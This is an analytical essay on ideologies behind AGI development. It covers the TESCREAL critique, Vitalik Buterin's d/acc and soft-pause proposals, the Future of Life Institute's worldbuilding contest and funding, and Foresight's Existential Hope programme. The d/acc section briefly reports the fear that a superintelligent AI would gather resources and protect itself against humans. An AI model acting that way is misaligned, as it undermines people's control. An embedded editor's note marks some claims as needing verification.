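Gebru and Torres argue in "The TESCREAL Bundle" (*First Monday*, 2024) that much of the motivation for building AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI, that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to give up on AGI and work on "defined tasks" that people can make safe.

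In the Truthdig article, Torres applies this to the dispute between longtermists and effective accelerationists. On a map of ideologies five feet across, Torres would put the two an inch apart, and the study of AI's present harms about three feet away. Torres grants that the two camps disagree over how dangerous AGI is and whether governments should regulate it, but calls this a family dispute.

There is good evidence that the two bodies of writing are related. Yudkowsky's institute, now among the most vocal opponents of AGI, was founded to speed up its development. Verdon named his company Extropic, after the extropians' favourite word. Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman at OpenAI, has said that he is a doomer about human-level AI and "basically e/acc" about everything else.

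The link to eugenics is also real, at least for transhumanism. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the term in 1957, was a leading eugenicist. But his views can't show that an effective altruist who buys malaria nets, or an engineer who tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has inherited his prejudices. Gebru and Torres need evidence about what people in these movements now write and build, and where they have it, the link to Huxley adds little.

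In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that these people share assumptions. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. But Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while Andreessen thinks that delay kills people. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech. The comparison helps explain why outsiders find the TESCREAL label useful, even though it would be a poor guide to which policies someone will support.

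Torres's own politics are a better example than the peasant. According to Brennan, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. Torres is therefore much closer to Yudkowsky than Yudkowsky is to Andreessen on what governments should do about AI in the next few years.

Gebru and Torres could answer that they don't want AGI, whereas most longtermists ultimately do. This difference matters more than Brennan allows, because people who hope for a safe AGI may decide to build it before someone careless does. Several of the companies now racing towards AGI had founders who said they feared it. People who hope for the same future can therefore join the same race even if they hold opposite views about the danger. Not all of them do, and those who campaign for a halt are not helping it.

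Brennan also replies that many people hold only some of the seven views. Someone can worry about advanced AI without wanting to become posthuman, and many people who build AI have never heard of these ideologies. Globaia gives much the same caveat in a guide to the paper, and says that the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI. Brennan's objection is therefore stronger against Torres's popular articles than against the paper.

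Torres also thinks the arithmetic is dangerous, and asks what people who believe in a future paradise for trillions would refuse to do to reach it. The worry is reasonable, because "Astronomical Waste" sets no limit on what a tiny reduction in risk could justify. Brennan answers that longtermist philosophers treat such conclusions as paradoxes to solve, and that in practice people stop before they reach them, which they call "getting off the crazy train". Brennan admits that nobody has a principled account of where to stop. Longtermists have mostly behaved better than their arithmetic requires, but the arithmetic could still be used to justify extreme acts.

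Other critics have widened the claim of a common outlook. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect, says that Andreessen has embraced the name "TESCREAList", so it isn't only a term of abuse. Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, calls effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. If she is right, the ideas don't drive what anyone does, and comparing their images of the future is largely a waste of time. Her view is hard to reconcile with Gebru and Torres's claim that the ideas started the race.

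Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025), in *Creating certainty where there is none*, studied assumptions rather than imagery. They read 31 texts about AI, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release: 13 by enthusiasts, 10 by people predicting catastrophe, 5 by critics of both, and 3 that gave several views. As a whole, the texts tended to treat human and machine intelligence as comparable, to describe AI as acting by itself, and to present its arrival in ways that leave voters little to decide. This suggests that optimists and pessimists share habits of thought as well as science fiction. But the researchers chose the texts for their prominence and analysed them as one debate, and they cite Gebru and Torres when they remark that the camps may have much in common, so their study is not independent support for that idea.

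If longtermists and accelerationists both got their ideas about space settlement from the extropians of the 1990s, the charge of co-optation is weaker, because neither group took those ideas from the other.

### Readers who see only the picture

Musk wants to "maintain the light of consciousness", and Verdon wants to "spread the light of consciousness to the stars". They use similar language even though Musk has given money to a group that called for a pause in AI development and Verdon started a movement against pauses.

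I know of no experiment in which people read passages about abundance and space settlement and guessed which writers wanted to slow AI down, but retellings of these passages give some idea of what readers remember.

Wikipedia's article on Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* says that the letter's posthuman narrator describes a wonderful existence and encourages its ancestors to do everything they can to bring it about. The article covers the conquest of ageing and suffering but omits the letter's warning about moths burned in pursuit of a brighter future. Chace (2016), in a piece also titled *Letter from Utopia*, recommends the letter as "extraordinarily uplifting" to show that Bostrom is not a prophet of doom.

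"Astronomical Waste" can be treated the same way because it makes its case for speed first. *An animated introduction to longtermism*, posted on LessWrong, says that delaying technological progress has an enormous opportunity cost. It puts the loss at 100 trillion lives for each second of delayed settlement, ten times the minimum in the current version of Bostrom's paper. A viewer who stopped there would have heard an argument for acceleration, though the video's makers meant to argue for something else.

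Jones (2023), reporting on the manifesto for Fortune, noticed that Andreessen treats settling other planets as a question of "when" and not "if". Bostrom's posthuman calls itself a possible future and hopes that its wish comes true. A careful reader could use this difference in wording to tell a booster from a conditional optimist, but that is hard to expect of someone who reads about space settlement in a slogan, or in an essay by the head of an AI company.

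The warning about the moths was easy to leave out because nothing in Utopia depends on it. The posthuman would be just as happy if its ancestors had been reckless and lucky. "Astronomical Waste" concludes by urging caution, and there the caution has lasted better. Pablo (2023) notes in an Effective Altruism Forum entry that writers who use the phrase "astronomical waste" now typically mean the loss from never settling space, or from settling it badly. Bostrom coined it for the loss from settling it late.

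## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

A month after Andreessen's manifesto, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed a conditional version of accelerationism called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". He said the "d" could also stand for decentralisation, democracy or differential. Under d/acc, engineers would still build quickly, but they would prioritise technologies that help people protect themselves and don't hand control to a small group.

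In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) accepts Andreessen's best argument, that even a decade of delay would be extremely harmful. He points to a century of rising life expectancy in which two world wars appear only as dips. But he thinks progress depends on deliberate effort. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels improved because people who worried about the climate spent decades developing them and funding research. This is close to Romer's conditional optimism, except that Romer relies on a tax, while Buterin relies first on changing what engineers want to build and donors want to fund. He would accept government intervention if that failed.

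### Why AI is different

Buterin grants that people who opposed earlier inventions, such as the printing press and the aeroplane, have always been wrong on balance. He thinks this record is a poor guide to AI, which he regards as a new type of mind that could overtake ours. He compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys, and too few events of that kind have happened for their average outcome to be reassuring.

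One of Buterin's fears is that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Almost any goal would give such a system reasons to gather resources and protect itself, and humans might get in the way of both. He admits that the argument is speculative, but says it has withstood more than a decade of scrutiny. He also doubts that survival would be enough. When he asked people to name a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, they most often chose Iain Banks's Culture novels. In these books, machines called Minds run a rich and peaceful civilisation, and Buterin thinks the humans in it are little more than pets.

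He also fears tyranny. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, but Buterin thinks a board of five people might control a whole country if AI did the spying and robots did the fighting. He therefore objects to plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power", even when the group means well.

### Defence and attack

Buterin sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to harm people or to defend against harm. He argues that good defences also protect freedom. Switzerland could keep its weak central government partly because mountains made it hard to invade. Similarly, if computers were secure, governments would have less reason to violate people's privacy in search of hackers.

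He wants to speed up work in four fields:

- Physical resilience, such as ways to live without long supply chains, because he expects disrupted supplies to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defence, which includes cleaner indoor air, cheap tests and vaccines that people can make locally.
- Cyber defence, for cases where everyone can agree who the attacker is. One of his examples is the zero-knowledge proof, which could show that you are a citizen of a country without revealing which citizen.
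- Information defence, for cases where people disagree about who is attacking. He likes Community Notes, which shows corrections on Twitter when users across the political spectrum approve of them.

Air filtration is the simplest case. Suppose that each person with a new virus infects 2.4 others, always indoors, and that rooms get two changes of clean air an hour. Filters that supply the equivalent of four more changes an hour would cut the amount of virus in the air to about a third. At low doses, the risk of infection is roughly proportional to the amount inhaled, so each infected person would infect about 0.8 others. Starting from 100 cases, the tenth round of infection would bring about 634,000 new cases without filters and about 11 with them.

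These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many rooms have filters. If only half of the infections would have happened in those rooms, each infected person would still infect 1.6 others and the outbreak would keep growing.

Air filters work against a virus whether it spread naturally or was released deliberately, and nobody can use them to infect a city. But a group planning to release a virus would want filters in its own building to protect itself. Filters therefore defend people best when everybody has them. This is a good reason for Buterin to care about who gets a technology as well as what it does.

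### Liability and the soft pause

Buterin admits that none of these fields deals with superintelligent AI, and in 2023 he had no firm answer to it. He distrusted proposals for a single world body to build it. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would prefer one organisation to have a ten-year head start or everyone to wait ten years. A majority chose waiting in all nine, though people who answer Buterin's polls don't represent the general public. He also doubted that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. He hoped that people would gradually merge with AI, beginning with tools that let a person and a machine edit a picture together and perhaps ending with minds running on computers.

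According to CryptoRank, Buterin later acknowledged that the essay had promoted good technology without offering strategies against the bad kind. Buterin (2025) tried to provide such strategies in *d/acc*. He first proposed making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for the harm they cause.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. A company worth £1 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of causing £100 billion of damage imposes an expected cost of £1 billion on other people, but its own expected loss is only about £10 million.

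Buterin's stronger proposal, if liability isn't enough, is a worldwide "soft pause" of a year or two at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare. ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025) reports that the pause would limit industrial hardware and could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent. With cuts of that size, a training run that now takes three months would take two and a half to 25 years.

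Such a switch seems to require the central power that Buterin fears. To avoid this, he proposes that AI chips stop working unless several international bodies sign a new approval every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so no government could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running. This is a clever safeguard against favouritism, but it wouldn't stop a country from making chips without the switch.

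Before this proposal, an effective accelerationist could have agreed with most of what Buterin wanted built. Few of them object to vaccines or secure phones, and in 2023 Buterin described d/acc as "a subspecies of e/acc". But Andreessen says that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths, and anyone who believes this without exception must oppose idling most of the world's AI chips. Buterin accepts that delay would lead to deaths but still thinks it might be worth it.

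### Technologies that serve both sides

Buterin praises Starlink, a satellite internet service, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war. Ukrainian forces have also used it to control drones, and a single company owns it, which fits poorly with a philosophy of decentralisation. Buterin responds to such cases by saying that useful ideas often have unclear boundaries. For example, people disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom, but they don't give up the idea of freedom.

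This is a fair reply about Starlink, because a donor who is unsure about satellites can pay for air filters instead. It is much less convincing about general-purpose AI, which may be the best tool for both attack and defence.

Buterin's thinking on computer security shows the difficulty. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written definition of what it should do. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* quotes his September 2026 argument that if AI can prove famous theorems, it can also prove that a complicated program is secure.

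Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders have the same AI, which has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If the defenders search first and repair 90 flaws, the attackers will probably find about nine of the remaining ten, and one may be enough. A proof would rule out every flaw that the definition covers, so the defenders would no longer have to search better than the attackers. This is why Buterin thinks computer security naturally favours defence.

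But he also says that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. And an AI that can write these proofs can presumably also hunt for flaws in unverified software. Defenders would have to replace a great deal of old code, because an attacker needs only one neglected program. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports a further worry that AI could weaken cryptography itself. Proving that a program implements an encryption method correctly doesn't help if an AI learns to break the method.

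Defensive technology may eventually solve a problem but arrive too late. Buterin notes that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes, but smog and the damage to the ozone layer gave people decades to respond. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, he explained why AI might leave less time. If all AI systems improve exponentially, a small lead stays small in relative terms, but if they improve faster than exponentially, the lead widens. For example, if a system's percentage growth rate is proportional to its capability, and one system starts at 1 and another at 1.1, the second will have reached 110 by the time the first reaches 10. Spreading defensive tools widely wouldn't help much then, so d/acc needs the soft pause most when AI is improving fastest.

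By calling his idea a kind of acceleration, Buterin may also help to make speed seem like the sensible default. He replies that developers need something to do. The safety movement mostly tells them to stop and e/acc supporters tell them they are already heroes, while Buterin tells them to build profitable things but choose them carefully. This may well be a better recruiting message than "pause AI", but he offers no evidence that it draws people away from e/acc rather than towards it.

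### Friends on both sides

Buterin had sought agreement before he published his 2023 essay. He thanked Nate Soares of MIRI and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, for comments on it. Two days after it came out, the physicist Michael Nielsen, who also writes about existential risk, praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) for bringing together many ideas that people often think are in tension. A commentator for Unchained, who considers accelerationists and their opponents two branches of one authoritarian ideology, still found Buterin far more nuanced than either group. The economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado, both sympathetic to faster growth, joined him for the *d/acc closing panel* (2024) at Devcon, an Ethereum conference, though this doesn't mean that they would accept a pause.

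Effective altruists had little reason to object to the central idea of d/acc, because they had it before Buterin did. He calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technology development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. He puts more emphasis on democracy, which has since brought him into conflict with part of the safety movement.

Scott Alexander (2026), an influential blogger, argues in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") that people who fear AI shouldn't all leave the leading companies. He would prefer a global pause. If that fails, he wants the companies that take safety seriously to be as far ahead as possible. They would then stop together, use their lead for safety research, and release superintelligence just before less careful rivals caught up.

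Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replies that this is functionally "basically the exact same thing" as an openly jingoistic plan for American dominance, since both have the good side hurry. That is a little unfair to Alexander, whose plan includes a pause and is only a fallback. But Buterin's underlying worry is sound. As EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) summarises it, if several laboratories each believed they were the careful one, they would end up racing one another.

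### Money and later use

Much of the work that Buterin describes in 2023 began with a huge accidental windfall in 2021 of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency named after a dog breed. The money started CryptoRelief, which has supported medical research in India, and Balvi, which pays for open-source work on air quality, vaccines and tests. He has also donated to the Future of Life Institute. CryptoRelief and Balvi were operating before he coined the term d/acc, so they are poor evidence that the idea attracts money.

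Buterin also has a financial interest in blockchains, which are among the technologies he wants to speed up. Almost 90 per cent of his wealth is in cryptocurrency. This is a reason to be more sceptical of his claims about blockchains than of those about air filters.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin reported progress on open-source vaccines, Community Notes and zero-knowledge proofs for government identity documents, as well as growing recognition of the value of clean indoor air. These are real developments in the fields he chose, but some of the projects are older than d/acc and might have done as well without it. The term has also spread, with the Foresight Institute writing a scenario around it and the d/acc research group studying its component ideas under the name "critical d/acc".

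Companies have also taken up d/acc, but they keep some of its conditions better than others. human.tech's *What is d/acc* explains that developers should favour defence over harm and spread power instead of concentrating it, which a company could accept while still opposing every pause. imToken, which makes a cryptocurrency wallet, says that d/acc is "not about hitting the brakes", although it wrote this after Buterin had proposed the soft pause. Defence is easy to remember because it is in the name, and decentralisation because it helps to sell wallets, but the soft pause has no such link to the name or the product. A customer who knew d/acc only from imToken would think it included no pause. Even so, this isn't co-optation, because Buterin also wants people to have secure wallets.

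In *Vitalik Buterin warnt*, Dobler (2026) reported in November that Buterin considers attempts to slow AI hopeless. He may still think a pause is desirable, but according to EconoTimes his recent proposals concentrate on spreading defensive AI tools. He also suggests splitting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, between jurisdictions so that no organisation holds them all. He has expressed sympathy for companies that publish their weights. Publishing weights may prevent a monopoly, but it makes a later pause harder because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

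## The Future of Life Institute's worldbuilding contest

In 2021 Buterin gave a large part of his Shiba Inu windfall to the Future of Life Institute. The following January, the institute announced a contest for hopeful visions of a world with AGI. It asked for worldbuilding, which means describing a future society in consistent detail, usually with a timeline and stories. Entrants could invent most of that society, but the institute required that AGI exist and that life be going well.

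### The brief

The Future of Life Institute announced the contest on the Effective Altruism Forum with a purse of "$100,000+". The prizes it listed ranged from $20,000 for the winner to $1,000 for each of ten fourth places, and totaled at most $70,000, including the judges' discretionary awards.

Each entry had four parts. Entrants wrote a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for every year, and two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in somebody's life in 2045. They also answered fourteen questions and made a video, a picture, a piece of music or something similar. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*, 144 teams with 352 members from 44 countries took part, and 20 entries reached the final.

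The ground rules set the contest's worlds in 2045, when "AGI has existed for at least 5 years". New inventions arrive quickly, and AI is changing one part of the economy after another. The United States, the European Union and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. The world has had "no major wars or other global catastrophes". It is "not dystopian", and people can expect a bright future.

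The institute soon explained that it wanted entrants to concentrate on how people might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets of power as AGI arrives. The first of the fourteen questions mentions the risks of very powerful AI and asks how the entrant's world has kept AGI safe and controlled, "at least so far". Others ask how countries avoided an arms race, whether wealth is more evenly shared, and which human rights people in the United States enjoy less than they did in 2022.

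These are good questions because they made entrants name conditions that many hopeful essays leave out. But entrants had fewer than 250 words to explain how their world had made AGI safe, compared with up to 2,000 for the two stories.

### What the rules excluded

Entries had to depict a world in which AGI existed by 2040 at the latest, so nobody could submit a good 2045 in which people had decided against building it. An entry could include a long pause in the 2020s or 2030s, provided that the pause ended in time to meet that deadline.

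The ban on global catastrophes also excluded worlds that reached safety through disaster. For example, an entry could not describe a world where an AI system helps to cause an epidemic that kills millions in 2031 and governments respond with strict controls that work. Such a story is fairly realistic, because governments often tighten safety rules only after people have died.

Several commenters on the announcement objected that AI would improve so fast after AGI that no balance between the United States, Europe and China could survive for five years. An organiser responsible for the rules replied that the aim was a scenario that was interesting but "not too interesting". The organiser cited a forecast on the website Metaculus that gave about a 20 per cent chance of more than five years passing between AGI and superintelligence. By that forecast, the rules described a fairly unlikely future,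 though the organiser added that even superintelligence might not transform everything at once.

Another commenter showed how a gradual takeoff could fit the rules. In this example, the world economy takes eight years to double and then two years to double again. If "AGI" means the AI that exists halfway through the first doubling, the second doubling ends six years after AGI arrives, and the world might still look familiar for most of that time.

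A more serious objection was that people who have to describe a good future will assume good luck. The commenter who raised it imagined asking writers in January 2020 for optimistic stories about COVID. The writers would have made the virus milder and the vaccines better than they turned out to be. A government that relied on those stories might have imposed lockdowns harsh enough to damage the economy but too weak to control the virus.

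The same thing can happen when every writer is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is easy to control, and that the chance of a good future is 0.8 if it is easy and 0.1 if it is hard. The overall chance of a good future is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31, and AI is easy to control in 0.24 ÷ 0.31, or about 77 per cent, of the good futures. If entrants chose good futures in proportion to their probability, about three quarters of the entries would describe worlds where AI was easy to control. Someone who read them all to learn about AI safety would become far too confident that AI is easy to control.

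An organiser agreed that it was more useful to imagine good decisions than good luck, and promised to consider changing the rules to emphasise this. The ground rules on the contest's website don't include this point.

One finalist later wrote that many of the entries were surprisingly gloomy about climate change and giant corporations, but not about alignment, because many contestants didn't realise it was difficult. This is only one competitor's impression, and it suggests ignorance more than careful selection, but either would give readers the same false confidence. The finalist's own entry relied on better decision-making institutions, including prediction markets, where people bet on what will happen. The finalist admitted that the entry made adopting these institutions seem effortless, when in reality it would be "a bit of a longshot".

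### Three winning worlds

The Future of Life Institute made a podcast, *Imagine A World*, about the eight winning worlds, and said it was not endorsing any one idea. The three worlds below give quite different explanations of why AI turned out well.

"Core Central", by a team of seven academics, won a second prize. It puts a single AGI system at the heart of government, and the Future of Life Institute asks listeners whether this would lead to a world "beyond" nation states. A single system might prevent an arms race because it would have no rivals. But everything would depend on whether people could trust the system and whoever could change it. Buterin would presumably dislike this world, even if its citizens lived well.

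"To Light" relies on transparency. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, tests reveal an AI system's true intentions and expectations before anyone releases it. People can check in advance whether this condition has been met. As of 2026, it has not, because researchers still have no test that does this reliably.

"Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, comes closest to depicting a world where people rejected AGI. According to the Future of Life Institute, its people have developed AGI but keep it from having much practical effect, while narrow AI, built for particular tasks, transforms the world. Medicine and therapy have improved, but inequality persists and people live in separate media bubbles with irreconcilable views.

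AGI seems to do so little in "Hall of Mirrors" that removing it might not have changed much else. At least one team, then, could imagine a fairly good future that hardly used AGI. Others might have described one with no AGI at all, but the rules didn't allow it, so the institute couldn't learn how many entrants would have chosen to include AGI.

### Buterin's gift

The institute had no obvious financial reason to make AGI look settled. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* rules out donations from Big Tech and from any company seeking to build AGI, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. The ban doesn't cover individuals with money in such companies. Musk funded the institute's first research grants, on AI safety, shortly after its founding in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board and has donated to it, was an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic.

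Buterin's gift to the institute is far larger than any other. Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, calls it a "massive cash infusion" for a group with about two dozen employees. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts it at $665.8 million. Buterin remembers a smaller sum. BitcoinEthereumNews' *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest* reports that he expected the institute to raise $10 million to $25 million, because so few people were trading the coin, but that it raised about $500 million. The larger figures probably reflect the coins' paper value when he gave them away. Even by his figure, the contest's advertised purse was only 0.02 per cent of the proceeds.

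The institute says that the gift is unconditional, that part of it serves as an endowment, and that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. A filing reproduced in Intellispect's *Future of Life Institute* shows $537.1 million in net assets, none of it restricted by donors.

The money has left the institute with little need to please other donors. An older version of the Future of Life Institute's *Finances* lists $17 million in spending for 2024 and $85,000 in income from individual and new donors. In 2025 the institute spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. It has also funded the Foresight Institute.

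The source of this money is harder to trace. The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million income in 2025 came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity whose board includes the institute's executive director. The institute itself had only $6.35 million in total assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. Lightcone may well hold what remains of Buterin's gift, but the accounts don't identify the original donor.

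In March 2026 Buterin said publicly that he disagreed with how the institute was using its money. The institute had won him over in 2021 with a plan covering AI, biological and nuclear risks, along with work to promote peace and better reasoning. It later turned to cultural and political action. He said the institute argued that AGI was approaching fast and that somebody had to counter AI companies' lobbying budgets.

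Buterin fears that large political campaigns will produce solutions that are authoritarian and easy to break. His example is the institute's work on biological risks, which concentrates on making AI models and biological synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. Because people can get round such refusals, he expects the next demand to be a ban on open-source AI, followed by support for a single "good-guy" company that dominates the world. He adds that governments usually exempt their own security agencies from such rules, although those agencies can be a source of the danger. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* quotes him as writing that such approaches "make the rest of the world your enemy."

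He still praised some of the institute's work, including a "pro-human" declaration on AI with supporters from the left and the right. He objects mainly to the method rather than to restraint, and has himself proposed a worldwide soft pause.

Buterin's complaint is better evidence of the institute's independence than anything on its website. He published his concerns after raising them privately several times, and a donor who controlled the institute wouldn't have needed to go public. He did influence it in one way, by choosing to fund it, but he did so for a plan that he thinks it has since abandoned.

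### From a bright 2045 to a ban

Anthony Aguirre, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, helped present the contest. In the institute's *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest*, the organisers explain that they wanted a world people would like to live in, set soon enough that most of today's population would still be alive.

Three years later, in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argued that people should not build AGI, at least for now. He proposed limits on the computing power used to train and run AI systems. He looked to tool AI for cures and prosperity. Tool AI is powerful AI that assists people, stays under their control, and has little capacity to act on its own. A world that followed his advice until 2045 would not be eligible for his contest.

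The institute's October 2025 statement is easier to reconcile with the contest. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The contest required AGI but not superintelligence, so an entrant could have described a world that followed both the contest's rules and the proposed ban.

By setting AGI as a premise, the contest's organisers were not necessarily recommending it. But the rules also called for a bright future, so someone who read only the stories could easily conclude that AGI was coming anyway and would probably be fine. That belief would help AI companies, which would rather argue about how to build AGI than about whether to build it.

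The institute's later campaign suggests that it didn't want to help accelerationists, but the campaign is weak evidence of what it wanted in 2022. The contest announcement is better evidence, though it is mixed. In it, the institute wrote that reducing large risks was only half of its mission, and that the other half was promoting beneficial uses of technology. One of its four goals for the contest was to improve its messaging. It worried that vivid pictures of disaster might lead people to "develop an opposition to the technology". It thought reassurance wouldn't be enough, because listeners also needed a good reason to tolerate any risk at all. It hoped the winning worlds would help provide one.

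The institute did want to make the public more willing to accept some risk from AI, which is much of what critics mean by public relations. But it wanted this for the sake of the benefits, not on behalf of the companies, whose money it now refuses. The Future of Life Institute's *Announcing Superintelligence Imagined* also offered $50,000 in 2024 for creative work that explained the risks of superintelligence. The institute did not side with the developers in March 2023, when it published its letter calling for a pause, although a critic who judged its loyalties by the 2022 rules alone would have expected it to.

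It is unclear whether the contest helped AI developers. Nobody seems to have measured what the entrants or the podcast's listeners believed before and after, and 352 entrants are too few to shift public opinion by themselves. The institute had hoped for a larger audience and discussed working with screenwriters and film-makers. The Future Vision XPRIZE has since taken this approach further by paying for hopeful films.

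<!-- Note to the editor: no research page covered *Keep the Future Human*, the October 2025 statement, Tallinn's investments or the grants to the Foresight Institute. Those sentences rest on general knowledge and need a check. The pages did not name the contest's judges, so the section leaves them out. -->

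## Foresight Institute's Existential Hope programme and its AI Pathways scenarios

The Future of Life Institute also pays other organisations to describe good futures. Since 2023 it has recommended at least $1.775 million in grants to the Foresight Institute, which runs the Existential Hope programme. The programme is useful for testing the claims about overlap and funding because it publishes a lot and one of its funders has strong views on AI.

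### The public case for "safe AI"

Foresight Institute's *Fund the science and technology of the future*, an appeal to donors, calls Existential Hope a "production studio" for podcasts, newsletters, videos and worldbuilding, meant to "make the public case for accelerating beneficial science and safe AI". The institute's older description is more modest and says the programme collects positive scenarios and maps the challenges to reaching them.

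So Foresight openly sets out to persuade people. The only conditions in that sentence are the words "beneficial" and "safe". Without them, the programme would be making the public case for accelerating science and AI, which Andreessen could support. Foresight had already used the word "accelerating" in a 2018 letter to its supporters, *Accelerating Toward Futures of Existential Hope*, more than three years before Jezos announced effective accelerationism, so it did not take the word from Andreessen's side.

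The programme's staff say their hope differs from naive optimism because they take risks seriously. *Existential Hope Day 2023*, by Foresight's chief executive Allison Duettmann and programme director Beatrice Erkers, calls for a balanced approach that "recognizes both risks and opportunities" (Duettmann and Erkers, 2023). The two also present Foresight's *The Existential Hope Podcast*, which explores how the future could be much better than today "if we steer it wisely".

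Almost any outcome would meet this condition. Foresight is more specific in its appeal to donors, where it says it wants people to develop AI openly, without "concentrating power or risk in the hands of a few". We could check this by counting the companies that control the most capable systems.

Some of the programme's work makes it hard to include any of the conditions for a good future. The Existential Hope Meme Prize has a $10,000 pool for people who "compress" positive futures into memes, videos and other shareable media. Its first edition, in 2025, drew nearly 400 submissions, and the judges included the psychologist Steven Pinker. A meme has room for a picture and perhaps a dozen words, which can show a glowing city much more easily than a condition such as inspection.

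### Guests on both sides

The programme's guests are better evidence of overlap than its slogans. The table below counts 21 of them. Nine appeared in issues 20 to 28 of the programme's newsletter, in a Foresight Institute archive that runs to July 2024. Another nine took part in the eight podcast episodes on the programme's page, Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope*. The last three were podcast guests between February and April 2026. The table puts each person in one group, based on their employer, known views or episode title.

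| Group | Guests | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for restraint on AI, or works for a group that does | Roman Yampolskiy, Stuart Russell, Gus Docker | 3 |
| Speaks about work at Google DeepMind, or works there | Zoë Brammer, Ankur Vora, Dorothy Chou | 3 |
| Argues for growth, risk-taking or expansion into space | James Pethokoukis, Jason Crawford, Marc Canal, Trent McConaghy | 4 |
| Venture investor | Danielle Strachman | 1 |
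| Mainly concerned with another subject | Audrey Tang, Jeremy Lent, Indy Johar, Ant Rowstron, Spencer Greenberg, David Pearce, Hannu Rajaniemi, Stuart Buck, Constance Li, David Eagleman | 10 |

These guests are not a random sample, and someone else might sort a few of them differently. Crawford, for instance, writes in favour of progress but also takes safety seriously.

Some of the guests sound like accelerationists. McConaghy, who founded a blockchain project called Ocean Protocol, told the programme that "the farthest goal is Dyson spheres and reshaping the cosmos". A Dyson sphere is an imagined structure around a star that captures most of its energy, so Jezos and bayeslord would presumably support this goal. Pethokoukis, who writes on economic policy, warned that "not taking any risks might be the biggest risk of all", which is close to Verdon's view of stagnation.

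But Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people can control AI only by keeping it narrow, appeared in the issue before Pethokoukis's. Docker works for the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause. Nearly half of the guests talked about other subjects, such as farm animals or choosing politicians by lottery.

Foresight evidently doesn't choose guests for their views on how fast AI should develop, since an accelerationist programme would have little reason to invite Yampolskiy. But the sample includes nobody like Gebru, who thinks that grand hopes for AGI are part of the problem. A listener who hears only one episode also gets only one side.

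### Who pays for Existential Hope

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommended $1,000,000 for Foresight in July 2023. The grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2023), mentions only one Foresight project, Existential Hope. In October, FLI recommended another $290,000, which a second notice, also called *Foresight Institute* (2023), describes as support for Existential Hope and for Foresight's maps of future technologies. In July 2026, a third notice, *Foresight Institute* (2026), announced $485,000 to expand the Existential Hope programme with "increased global participation and perspective". Some of this money probably came from Buterin's Shiba Inu coins.

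ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute* lists an income of $9.36 million and spending of $3.75 million for 2024. The two grants from 2023 would have covered about a third of that spending, so Foresight could probably survive without the Future of Life Institute. Existential Hope may depend on it much more. Only two of the twelve people on Foresight's staff list have the programme in their job titles, and $485,000 could pay for a large part of a programme that size.

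The other donors are harder to identify. The Foresight Institute publishes its tax return and audited accounts, but its About page doesn't list donors. Granted AI's *The Foresight Institute*, an entry in a database of charities, lists $186,000 from three foundations, far less than the Future of Life Institute alone recommended. The database relies on a tax form that only private foundations file, so it presumably misses gifts from public charities, companies and individuals.

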